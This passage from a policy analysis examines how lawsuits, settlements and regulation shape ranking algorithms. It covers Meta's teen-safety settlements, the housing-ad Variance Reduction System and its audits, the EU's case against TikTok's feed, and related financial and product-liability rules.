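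The rise in Meta's share price is weak evidence that the payment was too small to matter, because investors had been expecting a trial over $200bn. If Meta thought it had more than about a 9 per cent chance of losing that amount, paying $17.1bn was cheaper than going to trial. The lawsuits could have worried managers a great deal even though the outcome pleased shareholders.

Deterrence is also better measured against what Meta earned from the conduct at issue than against its total revenue, most of which comes from adults. Zuckerberg estimated in court that teenagers bring in less than 1 per cent of Instagram's revenue. Even if they brought in 1 per cent of the whole company's revenue, that would be only $2bn a year, and the settlement could cost Meta $1.71bn. On his figures, the payments would take most of what Meta earns from teenagers for a decade. But the estimate helped his defence,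 and it leaves out the revenue those teenagers will bring in as adults.

As in New Mexico, the payments are for past conduct and will not rise if the feed gets worse. The continuing deterrent comes from claims that the settlement did not resolve. Morris, citing Bloomberg, counts about 9,800 of these against the four largest social media companies, including about 2,000 from school districts. In May, Meta settled the first school district case due for trial, brought from Kentucky, after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had settled it (Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026)).

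Meta has since avoided further verdicts by settling with individuals. According to iDNES.cz's *Meta se dohodla na mimosoudním vyrovnání sporu o návykovost sítí pro děti*, it settled in late October with a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, the second two days after jury selection began in Los Angeles. YouTube and TikTok had already settled with both, so Snap was the only defendant left in the Mississippi case. A Meta spokesman said the company would keep defending itself in court.

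Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Meta had agreed to pay two teenagers a total of $7m. If the remaining 7,800 or so individual cases each cost the industry $3.5m, the total would be about $27bn. The average will probably be lower, because a company will pay more to avoid a test case whose verdict could influence thousands of others. Still, the sum is large enough that a manager could compare it with the revenue lost to a safeguard, which James's team could not do.

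To reduce what it pays in verdicts and settlements, a firm needs to know which of its choices would have avoided them. A negligence verdict does not specify how much weight a ranking system should give to comments, and a confidential settlement provides even less guidance. Courts can judge only the care they can observe. Liability may therefore lead firms to add many visible safeguards, such as time limits and parental controls, while barely improving the objective, a pattern that Meta's settlement fits.

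Lawsuits can also discourage a company from investigating whether its products harm users. According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, so a company that had studied its users less would have been harder to sue. A requirement to measure harm would counter this incentive, and the auditor's access to Meta's data is a step towards such a requirement.

Some changes followed the lawsuits. Meta made teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default in September 2024, the year after the states sued. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that the settlement proved "the prospect of paying real money works", but he also credited legislation pending in California. Nobody has a comparison group of similar companies that were not sued, so the effects of the lawsuits are hard to separate from those of new laws and bad publicity.

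### Objections on causation and free speech

Liability improves incentives only if courts attribute harm correctly. Biedscheid found that New Mexico has a teenage mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause", as quoted by Hendrix (2026). The experiments on ranking give little direct support for such a finding. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected an effect on well-being, though both studied changes to the feed rather than access to social media, and neither focused on teenagers. Average effects are also weak evidence about the individuals who sued.

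When a company's product is only one cause of a harm, a court also has to decide how much the company should pay. If Meta's apps take up a fifth of teenagers' social media time and a court charged Meta for the whole harm, Meta would also be paying for harm caused by its rivals. Proportional liability would avoid this, but it requires an estimate of each company's share, and time spent is a crude measure of harm. The settlement does not resolve these questions, because Meta denied the claims and the jury never reached a verdict.

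The free speech objections come partly from groups that are usually critical of Meta. EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, argues that the settlement is bad for everyone online because all users, including adults, will have to go through an age check. It also objects that teenagers can escape most of the restrictions only through their parents, who would learn a great deal about the teenagers' online lives. These harms are externalities of the constraint itself. To limit teenagers' use, Meta has to work out which users are teenagers, and it will make mistakes. If it had 100 million adult users in the settling states and wrongly classed 3 per cent of them as teenagers (both figures are invented), three million adults would face a two-hour limit until they proved their age.

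Calvert also reports criticism that the states used a lawsuit to obtain some changes that would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. By contrast, Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta had admitted its design can be regulated when it asked a court to approve the terms. Her claim overstates what a settlement means, because a company can agree to limits that a government has no power to impose.

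Free speech law may also help explain why the remedies don't change the objective. Choosing which posts to show people resembles an editor's work, but sending a notification at two in the morning does not, so a limit on notifications is easier to defend in court. Meta has fought restrictions on the feed harder than limits on timing. In November 2025, it asked a federal court to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). Nine months later, the company agreed to give teenagers in California and most other states a non-personalised feed if they ask for it.

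## Regulation: required constraints, tests and audits

A firm that loses a negligence case learns that it took too little care, but not what it should have done. Regulators can specify this in advance by imposing a limit, setting a target for a system's results, or requiring the firm to assess its own risks and models. Legislators can also make it easier for injured people to sue. The best measurements of a rule's effect on a large ranking system come from an American settlement about housing adverts, in which the fine was only $115,054.

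### Hard limits on brokers' orders

The SEC penalised Knight Capital under its market access rule, 15c3-5, which covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades.

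The SEC's rule requires a constraint on trading programs but doesn't regulate their objective, so a program can still be designed to seek any profit within the limit. The SEC had reason to require the constraint even for brokers that watch their own losses, because a runaway program can also hurt other traders and disrupt the market.

Brokers choose the size of the limit themselves, so they can easily comply with the rule by setting one too high to have much effect. If a trading desk normally holds $20m of shares, a limit of $50m would stop a runaway program early, but a limit of $5bn would hardly ever stop anything.

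FINRA, the industry body that examines American brokers, keeps finding problems with their pre-trade controls. In 2022, *Market Access Rule* listed firms that had no pre-trade limits on some trading venues and firms that could not show that their limits were reasonable. The 2024 findings include firms that exempted certain types of order from their checks. In 2025, FINRA described limits that made no sense for the firm's business, and firms that relied on several separate control systems without considering them together. The 2026 findings again include firms that lacked reasonable pre-trade limits.

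These lists give the types of fault but not how many firms had them, so they cannot show whether compliance has improved. Examiners look for faults and will usually find some. A better test would compare how often large trading errors occurred before and after the rule, but this would be difficult because such errors are rare and trading systems have changed a great deal since 2010. Knight's loss shows that a broker subject to the rule can have a limit without connecting it to its orders.

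### A target for who sees housing adverts

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its delivery of housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled within a week. The fine was the highest that the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta also had to stop using a tool that found audiences for housing adverts and build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

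The system starts with the people who fit the advertiser's chosen audience and have seen any advert on Meta in the past 30 days. It works out what share of all those recent advert views went to each group, such as men and women. It then compares these eligible shares with each group's share of the views of the housing advert:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience, but men receive 40 per cent of the advert's views and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent. That is the fraction of views that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

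To reduce the variance, Meta changes the advert's bids. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's technical paper, gives the formula:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality bid

In the earlier timber example, the job advert was worth 1 cent when the viewer was a woman and lost to a rival worth 1.5 cents. A multiplier of 1.6 would raise its value to 1.6 cents, enough to win. Meta set the upward multiplier at a level that, in past auctions, would have put a housing advert first about 40 per cent of the time.

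The software that decides when to apply the multiplier receives a summary of the viewer, built from data other than sex and race, and a deliberately blurred measurement of which groups the advert has reached too little. Meta trained it on simulated auctions to recognise when showing someone the advert would reduce the imbalance. Separate programs handle sex and race, and the system raises a bid only if both agree.

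The settlement set targets for the share of housing adverts whose variance stays within 5 or 10 per cent, and these targets rose in stages. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked Meta's results. The table covers adverts with more than 1,000 views and takes its figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023, 2024).

| Variance | Target, early 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
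|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods, and its results improved. But the series begins after Meta had switched the system on, so it has no baseline. Some adverts may have met the target for sex without the system. When Imana and colleagues ran their own adverts without it, variance by sex was below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 tests. Variance by race was further off target, so the system had more to correct.

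Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly because both used Meta's totals. Guidehouse also ran a more informative check by asking Meta to process an invented set of users and adverts. Meta adds random noise to its race estimates for privacy. In the test described in the Guidehouse report, this noise increased the measured imbalance, although it could in principle have hidden some of it. The average variance rose from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the share of adverts within 5 per cent fell from 54.2 to 32.9 per cent.

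#### What the target leaves out

The settlement's target is also a proxy. Imana and colleagues point out that it counts views rather than people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

The target also gives equal weight to every advert above the minimum number of views. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political adverts, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19 per cent received 78.9 per cent of the views. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could leave the race imbalance in its biggest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the 81 per cent target. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small campaigns.

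The third gap is that Meta can even out an advert's audience by showing it to fewer people, which seems to have happened in most of the hair product tests. A rule that total views must not fall would close this gap.

Despite these gaps, the legal target appears to have made a difference. In the hair product tests, the system did much less when the advert carried a job or credit label. Neither label has a legal target, although Meta says it uses the same technology for all three labels.

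Meta's earlier settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, in 2019, achieved less. Imana and colleagues cite an audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues, which found that demographic bias persisted in two of Meta's audience-finding tools despite the changes Meta had agreed to make.

Court oversight of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 settlement with Meta was to run only until 27 June 2026, according to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. If Meta then treated housing adverts as it treats job adverts, much of the imbalance could return. The settlement's target also did not apply to adverts for other opportunities, such as the courses studied in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*.

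### Disclosure, risk assessment and choice in Europe

Five articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act directly concern recommender systems, but the Act sets no numerical targets for them. Article 27 applies to most online platforms, and the other four apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in its terms of service which criteria matter most in its recommendations, and why |
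| 34 | Assess serious risks from its service at least once a year, including risks from its algorithms |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user |

A platform can satisfy article 27 without publishing its weights. For example, it can name watch time and likes as its main criteria. Unlike X's code, that would not let readers work out which of two posts would rank first.

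Few people take up the choice article 38 gives them. Only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users select the non-personalised feed, according to an EU official cited in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Tools to limit use also have low uptake. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that 1.8 per cent of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, according to an internal document shown at Meta's trial.

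Low uptake of the non-personalised feed could mean that users prefer the personalised one, which would fit the experiments in which people spent less time on chronological feeds. It could also mean that they don't know about the option or don't make the effort to look for it. Either way, an optional feed that few people use puts almost no pressure on a company to improve the default one.

Articles 34 and 35 could do more. Lawsuits can discourage a firm from studying harm, but article 34 encourages it to do so by making a poor risk assessment an offence in itself, so the regulator does not have to prove that a particular user was injured.

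The audit in article 37 is a weaker check, because the platform pays the auditor and can decline a recommendation if it explains why in writing. The auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement should be more independent, since a committee of states helps choose it, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*.

#### The case against TikTok's feed

The European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms, and its case against TikTok is the most advanced. In February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that the app's design was addictive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, describes the Commission's concern that endless scrolling puts users on "autopilot". In July, the Commission issued a preliminary finding on the protection of minors.

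On 6 November, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's ranking. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok broke article 34 by failing to assess this risk properly and article 35 by failing to reduce it. One official told reporters that this was the first time the Commission had directly addressed engagement-based recommendation.

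The most specific complaint, reported in Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, is the Commission's view that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. A hypothetical feed might score a video by the number of seconds a user is likely to watch, then subtract a penalty multiplied by the chance that the user will press "not interested".

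| Video | Expected seconds watched | Chance of "not interested" | Score, penalty of 20 | Score, penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dieting | 30 | 0.20 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| Cooking | 20 | 0.01 | 19.8 | 19.4 |

With the smaller penalty, the dieting video ranks first even though there is a one-in-five chance that the user will reject it. The larger penalty puts the cooking video first.

The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. The first two measures would change the algorithm's objective, which the American settlement over teenagers did not change.

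It is unclear whether dropping viewing time would help. YouTube adopted watch time because clicks rewarded misleading videos, and without viewing time TikTok might rely more on likes and comments, which have their own faults. Users also rarely state their preferences explicitly. None of the ranking experiments described earlier tested this change, so the suggestion that TikTok test its algorithm regularly may be the most useful of the four.

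A TikTok spokesperson quoted in Cybernews' *TikTok algorithm breaches EU rules, Commission says* called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said the company gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

The Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for sales of up to $186bn in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11bn. The Act also allows daily penalties if a platform does not carry out a final decision. These give the platform a continuing reason to change, unlike the fixed payments in Meta's settlements.

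So far, TikTok has paid no fine, although November's finding was the fifth time the Commission had accused it of breaking EU rules, according to mitk.am. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor", míní EK* reports that one part of the investigation, on advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 when TikTok made binding commitments. A similar settlement could change the feed faster than a fine that TikTok contests in court for years. But Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, warns against quick fixes and wants binding design rules for the whole industry.

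### Independent review inside banks

American bank supervisors took another approach in 2011. In guidance known as SR 11-7, they asked banks to keep a list of their models, have people who did not build a model check it, and compare its predictions with what happened. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge, incentives and standing to get a model changed. The ethics staff whom Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed often lacked that standing, even when they had the knowledge.

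A review of this kind can assess the objective only if the reviewer questions what the model predicts. The hospital software that predicted spending instead of illness would have passed a check of accuracy alone.

The guidance dealt mainly with losses to the bank, so it gave reviewers less reason to look for harm to anyone else. Its effect on those losses is hard to isolate, because banks were adapting to many other new rules after the financial crisis.

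### Liability without proof of carelessness

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. This avoids a weakness of negligence law, under which a court can judge only the care it can observe. Courts can also order a firm to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

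The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination on their own. A person whose depression resulted from a defective feed might have a claim, but somebody who paid too much for petrol or never saw a job advert would not. Claimants against social media companies would still face the problem of proving causation. Because the directive applies only to new products, evidence of its effect will take years to appear.

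### American state laws on feeds and prices

In 2024, California and New York each passed a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. These laws affect the objective more directly than an optional non-personalised feed does, because teenagers get the non-personalised version by default.

They are also more exposed to First Amendment challenges. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law in a case brought by NetChoice, a trade group. The court held that whether a feed is protected speech depends on how each company's algorithm works. Meta filed its own challenge two months later.

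New York requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A seller that displays this notice can keep the same objective for its algorithm. A federal judge dismissed a retailers' challenge to the law in October 2025.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 restricts the use of shared pricing software as part of an agreement to limit competition. The law could apply to a software supplier that acts as a hub for rival sellers, but probably not to the programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated, which learned to keep prices high without any agreement.

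### One feed under each kind of rule

To compare the designs, take the invented feed that counts a comment as 30 likes, and suppose that it has filled up with quarrels.

| Rule | What the firm would have to do | An easy way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit, such as no notifications at night | Stop sending them at night | Send more during the day |
| Outcome target, such as a maximum share of posts that surveyed users say they did not want | Get below the maximum by any means | Choose survey questions or users that miss the problem |
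| Disclosure of the main criteria | State that comments count heavily | Add a sentence to the terms of service |
| Optional chronological feed | Build it | Leave the ranked feed as the default |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Look for the quarrels and reduce them | Describe the risk as small until the regulator objects |
| Independent review of the model | Justify using comments as a proxy | Check only that the model predicts comments accurately |
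| Strict liability | Pay if a court finds that the feed is defective and injured somebody | Contest the cause of each injury |

An outcome target gives the firm a reason to lower the weight even if the regulator doesn't know the weight exists, and it lets engineers look for the cheapest way to comply. But it only works if someone can measure the harm. Counting the audience for a housing advert is fairly easy, but measuring a feed's effect on a teenager's mood is harder. Risk assessment is better suited to harms that are hard to measure, though its effect depends on how far the regulator is willing to press the firm.

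The lawyers quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics for Meta's (formerly Facebook) target advertising system* (2023) expected compliance to cost Meta much more than the fine. Advertisers also bore part of the cost, although tests by Imana and colleagues suggest this was avoidable. A regulator that checks only whether a company meets the target may therefore allow a poor design that leaves users and advertisers worse off.

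Rules with a high fixed cost favour large firms. If a yearly audit and risk assessment cost $3m (an invented figure), that would be 5 per cent of revenue for a platform that earns $60m a year, but less than 0.002 per cent for Meta. The Digital Services Act avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest platforms, but this leaves users of small platforms less protected.

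A rule that binds only one large firm can drive customers to its rivals. Only Meta had to meet the housing targets, so an advertiser unhappy with the higher cost could have moved to a rival without them. Neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues measured whether any advertisers did.
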